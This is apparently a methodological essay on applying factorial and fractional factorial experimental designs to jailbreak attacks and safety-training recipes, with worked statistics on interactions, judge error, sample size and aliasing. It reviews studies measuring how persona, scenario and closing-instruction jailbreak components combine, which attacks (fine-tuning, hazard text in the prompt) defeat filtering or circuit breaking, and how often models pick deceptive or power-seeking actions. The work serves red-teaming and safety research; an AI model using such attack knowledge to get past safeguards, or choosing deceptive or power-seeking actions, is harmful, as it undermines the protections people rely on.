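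Luo and Han address this with a fixed query budget, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. In the example, 16 queries per cell would give 56% in every cell and no interaction. But they set different budgets for different groups of attacks, from 5 queries to 80. They also sent 100 harmful requests with no attack at each budget. The average success rate across six models was 22.7% with 5 queries and 36.8% with 80, and on the weakest model, Vicuna, it rose from 58% to 98%. Anyone who built a factorial table from cells with different budgets would attribute some of that rise to the components.

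The randomness of a model's answers also affects the results. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. The average success rate of a single attempt changed little except at the highest temperatures, but success on individual prompts became much less predictable. At a low temperature, a prompt tends to work every time or never, so repeating it gains little. At a higher temperature, many prompts work occasionally, so an attacker who makes several attempts is more likely to succeed. A component that only made answers more variable could therefore seem to have no effect in a test with one attempt but seem effective in a test with twenty.

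### Errors by the judge

Suppose a judge recognises a fixed share of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears a fixed share of the rest (its specificity). If both shares are the same in every cell, the measured interaction equals the true one multiplied by

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would shrink a true interaction of 40 points to 34. The sign would not change, and an interaction of zero would stay at zero.

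Judge errors that vary between cells are more dangerous. For example, true rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% have no interaction. If the judge is perfect in the first three cells but wrongly flags 15% of the harmless answers in the combined cell, that cell's measured rate rises to 40.5%, which creates a spurious interaction of 10.5 points.

The roleplay experiment gives some reason to worry about uneven errors. The judge had to decide whether an answer gave concrete help towards a harmful aim, which is harder when the answer is a simulation or a report about a fictional operation. It labelled 8.1% of answers to bare requests "other", but 25.8% of answers to prompts with the persona and the scenario. For three of the models, the judge saw at most the first 256 tokens (perhaps 200 words) of each answer. If a component makes the model write a long preamble, the judge may not see harmful content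 that follows it.

In the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, and it had labelled 8,001 of these as harmful. The team then calculated how far each result could move if the uncertain labels were wrong in the most damaging way. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over four models.

| Result | Estimate | Bounds if any "other" label may be wrong | Bounds if any "other" or uncertain label may be wrong |
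|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the scenario, with U and no P | +38.4 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Effect of the closing instructions, with S and no P | +53.7 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Effect of the persona, with S and U | +12.4 | +3.1 to +26.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Interaction of S and U, no P | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Interaction of S and U, with P | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

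The two large simple effects remain positive under every possible relabelling of the doubtful answers, but neither interaction remains positive under all of them. An interaction is calculated from four cells instead of two, so more labels could be wrong.

The confidence interval for the +35.0 is calculated as if every label were correct. More requests would narrow that interval but not the label bounds, which are 18 times as wide.

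The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. The interaction would be −10.2 only if the judge erred in one direction in two of the cells and in the opposite direction in the other two. More plausibly, the judge might flag too many answers in the cell with both the scenario and the closing instructions. That error would account for the whole interaction in the three-model data only if just over half of the answers the judge called harmful in that cell were harmless (34.0 of the 65.8 points). That seems unlikely, so the positive interaction without the persona is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The evidence for the negative interaction with the persona is much weaker, since an error of about 9 points in a single cell would cancel it.

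Chowdhury and colleagues had no representative human audit of these labels. They could estimate the judge's errors in each of the eight cells, and correct the rates, by having people relabel only 200 answers per cell without knowing which prompt had produced each answer.

### Four times the sample, or sixteen

Interactions also need more data than main effects. Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an experiment has N independent answers spread evenly over four cells, and each answer has standard deviation σ.

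A main effect compares one half of the answers with the other half. Each half's average has variance σ²/(N/2), and the variances add up, so the standard error of the main effect is

√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction, as a difference of differences, combines four averages of N/4 answers each. Its standard error is

√(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N.

Because the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample for the same chance of detection. An interaction half as large has a quarter of the main effect's ratio of size to standard error, so it needs 4² = 16 times the sample. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) gives an example with the same proportions, in which a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations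 but 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

In a jailbreak experiment, σ is largest when the success rate is 50%, where it equals 50 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. With σ at 50 points, detecting a 10-point main effect takes 784 answers, a 10-point interaction 3,136, and a 5-point interaction 12,544.

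Gelman calculates that a study with a sample size chosen only to detect the main effect has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that do reach significance will average more than three times the true size, because only an overestimate can cross the threshold.

Sixteen times the sample of a main effect is a default for interactions that modestly change that effect, and jailbreak components often do more than that. If a component has no effect without its partner, the interaction is twice the main effect, and the two need the same sample. For A and B, with an interaction of 47 points and a main effect of 26.5, the interaction needs about 1.3 times the sample. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* makes the same general point for psychology, that the expected size of an interaction depends on whether the second factor reverses,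 removes or merely weakens an effect. An interaction among three components is even harder to detect. It is a difference between two interactions, so its standard error is 8σ/√N and it needs 16 times the sample of a main effect of the same size.

Fisher's claim that a factorial experiment measures interactions with "the same precision" as single factors holds for Yates's version of the interaction, which is half the difference of differences. Halving the estimate also halves its standard error, to 2σ/√N, the same as for a main effect, so the significance test doesn't change. But it does change what "as large as the main effect" means, since a halved interaction of 10 points is a full interaction of 20. Walwyn and colleagues trace a long dispute in medicine partly to confusion between the two definitions. In 1935 the statistician Jerzy Neyman called two-factor interactions "practically undetectable",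 and an influential 2002 paper recommended recruiting four times as many patients. Walwyn and colleagues reply that this is not true of factorial trials in general, and that a trial detects main effects and interactions about equally well if their sizes, by Yates's definitions, are similar. To avoid this confusion, a team planning an experiment should state the smallest interaction it cares about as a difference of differences in percentage points.

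### Repeated requests, repeated training and repeated tests

The calculation above assumes independent answers, but most jailbreak experiments send the same requests through every cell. A request that is easy to attack raises the rate in all four cells, and the difference of differences cancels this shared effect. If the outcomes for one request have a correlation of ρ between any two cells, the variance of the estimated interaction is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs half as many answers.

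To get the benefit, the analyst has to keep each request's results together. The simplest way is to calculate the difference of differences for each request and then average over requests.

The same correlation means that counting answers instead of requests overstates the sample size. Chowdhury and colleagues collected 128 answers per request, from four models, four wrappers and eight cells. If a request is unusual, all 128 answers may be. They therefore grouped requests with identical text into families and bootstrapped their intervals over families. They drew 256 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench families at random, with replacement, recalculated every result, and repeated this 5,000 times. The effective sample size is closer to 456 families than to 58,496 answers. It could be even smaller, because Luo and Han mention that AdvBench contains duplicated entries, and requests that ask for the same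 thing in different words would count as separate families. The bootstrap also keeps the four models and four wrappers fixed, so the intervals don't cover results for a wrapper that wasn't tested.

For training recipes, the sample size that matters is the number of trained models. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Suppose the attack success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the researcher tests each model on 1,000 separate requests. With one model per cell, the standard error of the interaction is 6.8 points, and even unlimited requests would only reduce it to 6.0. With four models per cell, each tested on 1,000 requests, it falls to 3.4 points, which is just enough to detect an interaction of 10 points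 but requires 16 training runs.

DeepRefusal's interaction of −36 points has a standard error of about 8.7 points from sampling alone. It would lose statistical significance only if each model's success rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of more than about 8 points.

Testing many interactions also makes false positives more likely. Seven components have 21 pairwise interactions. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 21 tests, it roughly doubles the sample that each one needs.

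Chowdhury and colleagues don't adjust their intervals for multiple comparisons, but this hardly affects the +35.0, which is more than 30 standard errors from zero. The problem is more serious in the code-generation study, which compares GPT-4o-mini's best result with a single constraint (82.9%) to its worst with three (73.2%) and reports p = 0.004. With six single-constraint conditions and eight three-constraint conditions, the team could have made 48 such comparisons, and it picked the most extreme one after seeing the results. A Bonferroni correction for 48 tests would raise the p-value to 0.19. That correction is too strict because the comparisons overlap, but 0.004 is far too low.

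The test is McNemar's, which compares two conditions on the same problems, so it also doesn't test for an interaction. Two conditions can differ substantially even when every effect is additive. A test for the interaction has to use all the cells in the interaction's formula.

The research-methods blog Data Colada describes a related mistake, inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. If the persona's effect were 12 points with the scenario (p = 0.04) and 9 points without it (p = 0.12), the interaction would be only 3 points, which is probably noise. The code-generation study uses similar reasoning when it treats the lack of any significant comparison for GPT-4.1-mini as support for a difference between model families. A direct test would estimate the interaction in each model, subtract one from the other and put a confidence interval on the result. The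 result combines the errors of both estimates, so showing that two models respond differently to a combination takes even more data than showing that the combination matters in one of them.

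## Fractional factorial experiments for costly training runs

Testing every combination of k two-level components of a safety-training recipe requires training 2^k models. That is 32 models for five components and 128 for seven, and using a second seed doubles these numbers. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced subset of the combinations. For example, a half fraction of the five-component design takes 16 models. IMPROVE-2 was a quarter fraction, using 32 of its 128 possible combinations.

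A fraction saves money only when each cell has a cost of its own, as with training recipes, where each cell requires training a separate model. With attack prompts, the cost depends mostly on the number of answers, and for a total of 3,200 answers, 16 cells of 200 estimate the effects about as precisely as 32 cells of 100. Chen (2026) explains why in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*. Doubling the answers per cell halves each cell's variance, but with half as many cells, each one counts for twice as much in the estimate, so the total variance is the same. (A fraction's true variance can be slightly smaller on average, but the usual standard error doesn't reflect this.) A researcher testing attack prompts may as well run every cell.

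### Building a half fraction

The roleplay experiment is a convenient example because all eight of its cells are known. We code each component as −1 when absent and +1 when present. The full design for the persona (P) and the scenario (S) takes four rows. In each row, we set the closing instructions (U) to the product of the codes for P and S.

| P | S | U = P × S | Components present | Harmful compliance |
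|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | U | 26.4% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | P | 17.7% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | S | 19.3% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | P, S and U | 80.2% |

Multiplying both sides of U = PS by U turns the left side into a column of ones, which statisticians write as I, because U × U is 1 in every row. The result, I = PSU, is the defining relation of the design. The other four cells, where the product of the three codes is −1, form the complementary half.

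The defining relation shows which effects the design mixes. Multiplying it by P gives P = SU, so the persona's main effect has the same column of signs as the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions. No calculation on these four cells can separate the two effects. Likewise, S = PU and U = PS.

The next table gives each component's effect, in percentage points, as a researcher would estimate it from either half and from all eight cells.

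| Component | Aliased with | Half with P, S, U and PSU | Half with none, PS, PU and SU | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (P) | SU | 26.1 | 10.9 | 18.5 |
| Scenario (S) | PU | 27.7 | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| Closing instructions (U) | PS | 34.8 | 26.2 | 30.5 |

The first half estimates the persona's effect as (17.7 + 80.2)/2 − (19.3 + 26.4)/2 = 26.1 points. The average interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions is 15.3 points, or 7.6 under Yates's convention of halving interactions. The first half adds those 7.6 points to the persona's true main effect of 18.5, and the second half subtracts them. A researcher with only the first half would therefore rate the persona almost as strong as the scenario, but with only the second half would rate it less than half as strong.

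The first half at least shows a sign that its estimates are unreliable. If its three effects simply added up, harmful compliance for the bare request would be −8.4%, which is impossible. The second half looks much more reliable because it predicts 76.7% for the full wrapper, close to the observed 80.2%, but its estimate for the persona is still off by 7.6 points.

Strong interactions can even make a useless component appear to have an effect. The invented detector and refusal rule cut attack success from 60% to 10%, but only when both are present. If we add a third component that does nothing and run the half fraction that tests each component alone and all three together, the attack success rates are 60%, 60%, 60% and 10%. Each component, including the useless one, then appears to lower attack success by 25 points. In the other half fraction, which tests no components and each pair, the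 useless component appears to raise attack success by 25 points.

Running the complementary half separates the persona's main effect from the interaction that was mixed with it. The average of the two persona estimates is 18.5, the true main effect, and half the difference between them is 7.6, the interaction. As Chen notes, the two halves together are equivalent to a full design planned in advance, provided that the outcomes don't depend on the stage. If the judge became uniformly stricter between stages, only the three-way term would be affected, because each half compares only its own cells. But a new version of the base model could change the components' effects themselves, and then combining the halves would no longer give the correct estimates.

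### Resolution III, IV and V

Half fractions of larger designs are safer because their defining relations are longer.

| Components | Cells | Defining relation | Resolution | Main effects share signs with | Pairwise interactions share signs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 of 8 | I = ABC | III | Pairwise interactions | Main effects |
| Four | 8 of 16 | I = ABCD | IV | Three-way interactions | Other pairwise interactions |
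| Five | 16 of 32 | I = ABCDE | V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |

Each product in a defining relation is a word, and the resolution is the number of letters in the shortest word. Smaller fractions have several words. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) works through a design with seven factors in 16 runs. Four factors form a full design, and the other three follow the rules E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. Each effect shares its signs with seven others, so the estimate of A's effect includes the interactions BE and DG, among others. The shortest words, ABE and ADG, have three letters, so the resolution is III.

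The choice of rules matters as much as the number of runs. With E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD, every word has four letters, so the same 16 runs have resolution IV and the main effects are clear of all pairwise interactions. An experimenter can easily get the resolution wrong. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure*, a 2026 paper on image models, describes an eight-run design for five factors as resolution IV. Its rules, D = AB and E = AC, produce the three-letter words ABD and ACE, so the resolution is III. A reader who trusted the label would wrongly assume that the main effects are clear of pairwise interactions.

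### What a fraction takes for granted

An analyst who interprets a fraction's estimates as main effects and pairwise interactions relies on assumptions about the results in the cells that were not run. Effect sparsity means only a few of the possible effects are large. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than pairwise interactions, and pairwise interactions larger than three-way ones. Heredity means two components rarely interact unless at least one has a sizeable main effect.

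Researchers have studied all three regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. But a regularity found across many systems may not hold in each one, and the roleplay attack fits poorly. All of its components are active. On Yates's scale, which halves the pairwise interactions and quarters the three-way term, the pairwise interactions are 7.6, 4.3 and 1.0 points. The three-way interaction is −9.4 points, larger in magnitude than any of them.

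Attacks may be hard to study with a fractional design, because people assemble them from parts that are supposed to depend on one another. Safety-training recipes might be easier, although DeepRefusal's two components had an interaction of −36 points against the automated search.

Researchers can also draw combinations at random, which avoids choosing one fixed subset. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proves that including each component with probability one half is close to optimal, whatever the highest order of interaction in the model. Random draws suit attack prompts, where a researcher can test thousands of combinations. But with only 16 training runs, chance could easily leave one component in 11 models and another in five.

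### Eight versions of a coding agent

The ablation by Ho and colleagues shows what a resolution IV design can and can't settle. It concerns capability, not safety. The team gave a coding agent four aids for writing the input files of scientific simulators:

- retrieval (R), which searches the simulator's documentation by meaning;
- a final check (S), which stops the agent from finishing until its files are valid;
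- an optional check (X), the same test as a tool the agent can call while working;
- memory (M), a short sheet of useful terms and patterns.

They ran eight of the 16 combinations, those with no aids, two aids or all four, with three runs of each on 17 tasks. The defining relation is I = RSXM. In this design, the six pairwise interactions form three pairs, and the two interactions in each pair cannot be told apart (Rocke, 2025, *Fractional Factorial Designs*). Here the pairs are RS with XM, RX with SM, and RM with SX.

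The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the files match a correct set. Retrieval lowered it by 0.037, and the other main effects were 0.011 (X), 0.008 (M) and −0.008 (S). The spread between repeated runs implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the harm from retrieval is clearly larger than the noise. The two checks were the most likely pair to duplicate each other, since they apply the same test. The design cannot separate their interaction from the RM interaction, and the combined estimate is close to zero, which could mean that neither pair interacts or that the two interactions cancel.

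The team also ran one of the missing combinations, S, X and M without retrieval, as the best one predicted by the main effects, and it scored 0.911. However, the main effects above predict that leaving out S as well would be best. That combination was already in the fraction and scored 0.921. The difference between the two scores is well within the noise.

When the same eight cells were run on another simulator, OpenFOAM, the final check raised the score by 0.168, and no other aid changed it by more than 0.007. Most of the gain in that study came from preventing the agent from submitting incomplete work. The active ingredient depended on the simulator, much as DeepRefusal's depended on the attack.

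### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied a resolution V design to real training runs. This study is also about capability. The models are small, with about 51 million parameters active at a time, and each was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The outcome is the loss, measured in nats, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token.

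| Change | What it does | Main effect on loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (E) | Sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks | −0.0983 |
| Muon (M) | Uses a different rule for updating the weights | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid (H) | Replaces six of the eight attention layers with a running memory | −0.0365 |
| Normalisation (S) | Rescales the model's internal signals at more points | −0.0194 |
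| Gate (G) | Adds learned controls on attention, paid for with narrower layers elsewhere | +0.0018 |

Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations (those with one, three or all five changes), each with two seeds. The defining relation is I = GMSEH. The gate's estimate therefore also contains the four-way interaction of the other changes, and repeating the runs can't remove it.

Adding only the gate to the unmodified model lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, about as much as normalisation did on average, so a researcher relying on an add-one-in ablation would have chosen to include it. Across the 16 combinations, however, the gate's average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

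The effect of the gate alone also tests the design's assumption that interactions of three or more changes are all zero. Under that assumption, the first seed's results predict that the gate alone raises the loss by about 0.001 nats. It instead lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, nearly four standard errors from the prediction, although this measurement depends on a single run of the unmodified model. Some higher-order interactions are therefore probably nonzero, but each could still be tiny because the gap of 0.020 nats could be spread across 16 of them.

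The runs in this half don't directly show whether to remove the gate from the full recipe. Any two of its cells differ in at least two components, so no pair of them measures a simple effect. The combination of all five changes had the lowest loss of those tested, but the same combination without the gate is in the other half.

Six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than the margin of error, and their pattern was similar for both seeds (a correlation of 0.94). Sengupta calls the interactions small. The largest, between Muon and the hybrid, is +0.0122 nats. Adding the margin of error brings it to about 0.017, which is below the 0.02 that Sengupta treats as practically important. But this figure is only half the difference between the hybrid's effect with Muon and its effect without it. The full difference is 0.024 nats. If three-way interactions are negligible, the hybrid lowers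 the loss by 0.049 nats without Muon and by 0.024 with it, so Muon halves the hybrid's benefit.

The repeated runs also showed that the first estimate of the noise was far too high. With one seed, the model has 16 coefficients to fit to 16 results, which leaves nothing from which to estimate random error. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are inactive (effect sparsity) and takes their typical size as noise. It gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between runs of the same recipe, whereas the repeated runs gave 0.0036. The sparsity assumption had failed because most of the effects were real, and counting them as noise made the analysis too cautious. Only the experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out under the first estimate, but normalisation and several interactions also did under the second.

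The same 32 runs could have covered all 32 combinations once each. Chen's argument implies that this design would have estimated the main effects about as precisely. Sengupta would have had data on the missing combinations but, without repeated runs, no direct measurement of noise.

### A design for five components of safety training

Searches of AI preprints turn up no fractional factorial experiment on safety training. *ReSI* (2026) describes a related method, a staged screening of training recipes. It first tests combinations of attack sources and training methods in small trials that all use the same number of examples. Recipes with modest gains but plenty of spare data get a second, larger trial, and the best performers go on to full-scale training. This is a sensible way to shortlist recipes, but the ranking doesn't show how much each component contributes.

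Fractional designs are also best suited to screening. Walwyn and colleagues give the example of ENACT, which tested six changes to the feedback clinicians receive from national audits. It assigned 638 participants to 32 of the 64 combinations, and the aim was to drop clearly ineffective changes before a real-world trial. *TCARD* (2026) applies a related family of two-level designs to prompt engineering for language models.

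A comparable experiment on safety training might use the following five components. The design is hypothetical. The right-hand column gives each component's matched replacement.

| Component | Replacement when absent |
|---|---|
| J: jailbreak examples with refusals | The same number of plain harmful requests with refusals |
| L: harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers | Ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers |
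| T: a short reflection on the request before each refusal | The same refusals without the reflection |
| W: refusals that only explain the reason | The same explanations after a stock refusal sentence |
| C: answers that begin harmfully, break off and refuse | The same requests, refused from the start |

Each factor has some published support. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found that three training methods all benefited from more jailbreak examples. *FalseReject* (2025) offers data and a test set for over-refusal, which L is meant to reduce, and *Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes the reflection for the same problem. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), stock refusal sentences become associated with surface features of harmful prompts, so harmless prompts with those features also trigger refusals. C comes from DeepRefusal.

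A factorial design needs components that an experimenter can switch independently. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues tested, would be a poor sixth component because it replaces many refusals with partial answers, leaving fewer refusals for T and W to act on.

The half in which the product of the five codes is −1 is better for a developer. It contains the recipe with no added components, the ten recipes with two and the five with four. Adding the full recipe as a seventeenth cell gives all five leave-one-out effects, because each four-component recipe lacks one component. Adding the unmodified model to Sengupta's half gives the add-one-in effects instead.

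**Seeds.** *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used one recipe and one seed for every model in a small refusal-training test, so a recipe's effect can't be separated from luck. Here the team could train the bare and full recipes with four seeds each and the other 15 with one, making 23 runs in total. If results vary between seeds by 3 points and each model faces 1,000 requests, as in the earlier example, the 16 cells of the half fraction estimate main effects with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard error for pairwise interactions is 3.4 points, small enough to detect an interaction of about 10 points.

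At DeepRefusal's 45 minutes per model, the 23 runs would take about 17 hours, and training all 32 combinations once would take 24 hours. A team with a model that small should train all 32. The fractional design is worth using, despite its ambiguities, when each run takes days.

**Outcomes.** The team should measure attack success separately for each kind of attack, including kinds absent from J. It should also measure how often the model refuses benign requests, how useful its answers to them are, and how it performs on ordinary tasks. L, T and W exist mainly to prevent wrongful refusals, which attack success doesn't measure. The attacks need to be strong enough to succeed fairly often against the bare recipe, or a floor effect will hide most of the interactions.

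A half fraction has no spare runs, so if one of the 16 models fails to train, the other 15 are too few to estimate all 16 coefficients. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned to test 242 configurations of a document-search system but completed only 167 because of limits on computing services. Those were still enough to estimate the main effects and 28 pairwise interactions, but the experiment lost one level of one component. A safety-training team should reserve some budget for replacement runs.

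**Follow-up runs.** What to train next depends on the first results. If one component shows no main effect and no interactions, the team may not need to train more models, because the first 16 already include every combination of the other four components exactly once. Lin and Stufken call this the projection property, and it holds whichever component has no effect.

Suppose instead that J and C seem to interact strongly. Their contrast also contains the three-way interaction of L, T and W. The design already includes three of the four combinations of J and C with L, T and W present, so one additional recipe, with only L, T and W, completes a two-by-two table. This table measures the interaction between J and C in the recipe that the developer is likely to use. But it compares single models, so each cell needs several seeds.

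If many of the contrasts are large, the team should train the 15 remaining recipes of the other half, because filling gaps one at a time would end up costing more. It should retrain the bare recipe at the same time, to check that the software and the judge haven't changed. The winning recipe's measured advantage is probably inflated, because the team picked the best of many noisy results. To estimate it fairly, the team needs new seeds and requests that played no part in the choice.

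## Experiments that combine components of safety training

Several teams have run small full factorial experiments on safety training, testing all four combinations of two components. Other studies use nested designs, which add components one at a time and keep the earlier ones, as some ablation tables do. Others use sequential designs, which apply complete defences to the same model one after another, so the result can depend on the order.

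### Refusals and risk handling in a computer-use agent

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to operate a desktop computer. They trained every version on recordings of successfully completed tasks (2,199 in the full recipe) and gave all versions the same number of training steps. They crossed two safety components. The first was 460 recordings of an agent that meets a hazard, such as a phishing page, avoids it and finishes the task. The second was 81 recordings of an agent that refuses because the instruction is harmful or the task has no safe solution.

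| Safety data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Risk handling | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Both | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| Refusals, with more refusals in place of risk handling | 43.21% | 66.70% |

The refusals raised harm avoidance by 61.0 points without the risk-handling recordings and by 53.3 points with them. The risk-handling recordings raised it by 6.3 points without the refusals and lowered it by 1.4 points with them. The 81 refusals, 3% of the full dataset, therefore produced nearly all the protection. The interaction of −7.7 points could be noise. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 300 tasks, and at that size the interaction would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, before any variation between training runs.

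This outcome is a poor test of risk handling because, as Kang and colleagues point out, an agent counts as avoiding harm whether it works around the hazard, refuses or fails at the task. They look for the benefit of continuing safely in the last row of the table, which shows the completion rate on ordinary tasks. That rate was 6.5 points lower when extra refusals replaced the risk-handling recordings than with the full recipe. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that risk handling preserves usefulness, but 5.3 of those points come from the extra refusals. Leaving out the risk-handling recordings without adding refusals lowers completion by only 1.2 points.

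The team then added a stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to the full recipe. Task completion rose to 54.17% and harm avoidance fell to 64.30%. They didn't repeat this stage for the other three cells, so nobody knows whether the protection would have lasted as well without the risk-handling data.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under a written policy

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tests supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately and together. The training teaches a vision-language model to reflect on its draft answer, guided by a safety policy, and revise it. Averaged over three jailbreak attacks, the share of safe answers was 43.9% with neither stage, 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone, 90.2% with fine-tuning alone, and close to 100% with both.

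The paper calls both stages "indispensable", which seems too strong given that one of them reaches 90.2% by itself. It is hard to tell whether the stages reinforce each other, because the combined result is close to 100%. Adding their effects in percentage points would give an impossible 127.9%, while adding them in log-odds would give 98.1%. The results on the hardest attack are more useful. There, 59.5% of answers were safe with reinforcement learning alone, 90.5% with fine-tuning alone and 97.0% with both. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning therefore cut unsafe answers by about two-thirds, from 9.5% to 3.0%.

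### Filtering and circuit breaking

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a component from the start of training with one from the end. They wanted to keep open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, from providing knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Pretraining-data filtering removes text on a topic before the model trains on it. The team's strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. To train every model on 550 billion tokens, they repeated some of the remaining documents in the filtered data.

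Circuit breaking adds a small set of weights to a finished model and trains them to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, but to push its activity on harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. Harmful knowledge may still be in the weights, but the model can no longer process it normally.

The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* reports results for all four cells without an attack. The hazard questions are four-way multiple choice, so random guessing scores about 25%.

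| Test | Neither | Strong filter | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, all options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| Hazard questions, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 54.1% | 52.6% |

The combination removes more knowledge than either component alone in the first row but not in the second, where filtering alone already reaches chance. The interactions are +3.1 and +8.9 points, meaning that each component removes less knowledge when the other is present, mostly because scores can't fall much below chance.

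The benefit of combining also depends on the version of circuit breaking. A variant with an extra adversarial step scored 27.4% in the first row without filtering and 27.8% with it. General ability fell by about 3.5 points with both components, compared with 0.5 and 1.9 points with each alone. But a recipe that used a milder filter in the last stage of pretraining and then circuit breaking had almost the same hazard scores and 56.5% general ability, so a developer would probably prefer it.

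O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from all four cells under attack, and they present those results as graphs.

| Attack | Stronger component alone | Does the combination beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions in the prompt | Circuit breaking | Yes |
| Automatically optimised prompt text | Filtering, on average | No, about the same |
| Interference with internal activity | Depends on the question format | Yes |
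| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Filtering | Perhaps slightly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Circuit breaking | It beats filtering, which gives no protection |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied | Neither | No, every version fails |

The pattern makes sense because a filtered model has little hazardous knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. It resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but it still answers correctly when the prompt contains the hazardous information. Circuit breaking prevents this, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it, even on harmless encyclopaedia text. Each component therefore defends against an attack that defeats the other, but an attacker who uses both attacks in turn still succeeds.

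These models had no training in refusing requests, so the experiment tests what a model knows and can use. It also lacks a control for circuit breaking, because the models without circuit breaking got no extra training in its place.

The team tried a third component, documents containing deliberately false biology, but only on top of the strong filter. The documents didn't clearly help and often raised the hazard scores. The team didn't test the false documents without a filter, so this part of the study is nested, and the documents' effect on an ordinary model is unknown.

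### When later training reverses an effect

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also crossed filtering with another component in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of the same size. Their filter removed text about AI, and the other component was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They measured how often the model picked the misaligned of two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. They gave all four models the same post-training and tested them before and after it, which makes eight cells.

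| Misaligned choices | Neither | Filter | Documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 30.9% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| After post-training, no system prompt | 34.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 15.6% |

Before post-training, the filter lowers the rate of misaligned choices by 13.8 percentage points without the documents and by 5.0 with them. On that scale, the filter and the documents look like partial substitutes. In log-odds, the filter has a slightly larger effect when the documents are present. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale, so the interaction isn't good evidence about mechanism.

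The interaction with post-training doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because the effect changes direction. Post-training cut misaligned choices by 9.8 points in the model with neither component but raised them by 4.0 points in the model with the documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training data covered misuse, such as toxic requests, but not the loss-of-control risks in their questions. The question format also changed somewhat between the two tests, which might account for part of the rise.

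Documents about AIs behaving badly made misaligned choices more common before post-training but less common after it, so a team that tested at only one stage would have misjudged their effect. Spreading the documents throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 50.8%. After post-training, the same model's rate was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, depending on the system prompt.

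The timing of the good-behaviour documents mattered as well.

| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned before post-training | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Last 9% of base training | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra stage at the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Documents added later in training had more effect before post-training, but not after it. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the first model was trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the others. Each model also comes from a single training run. Repeats would have taken a lot of compute, since one run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

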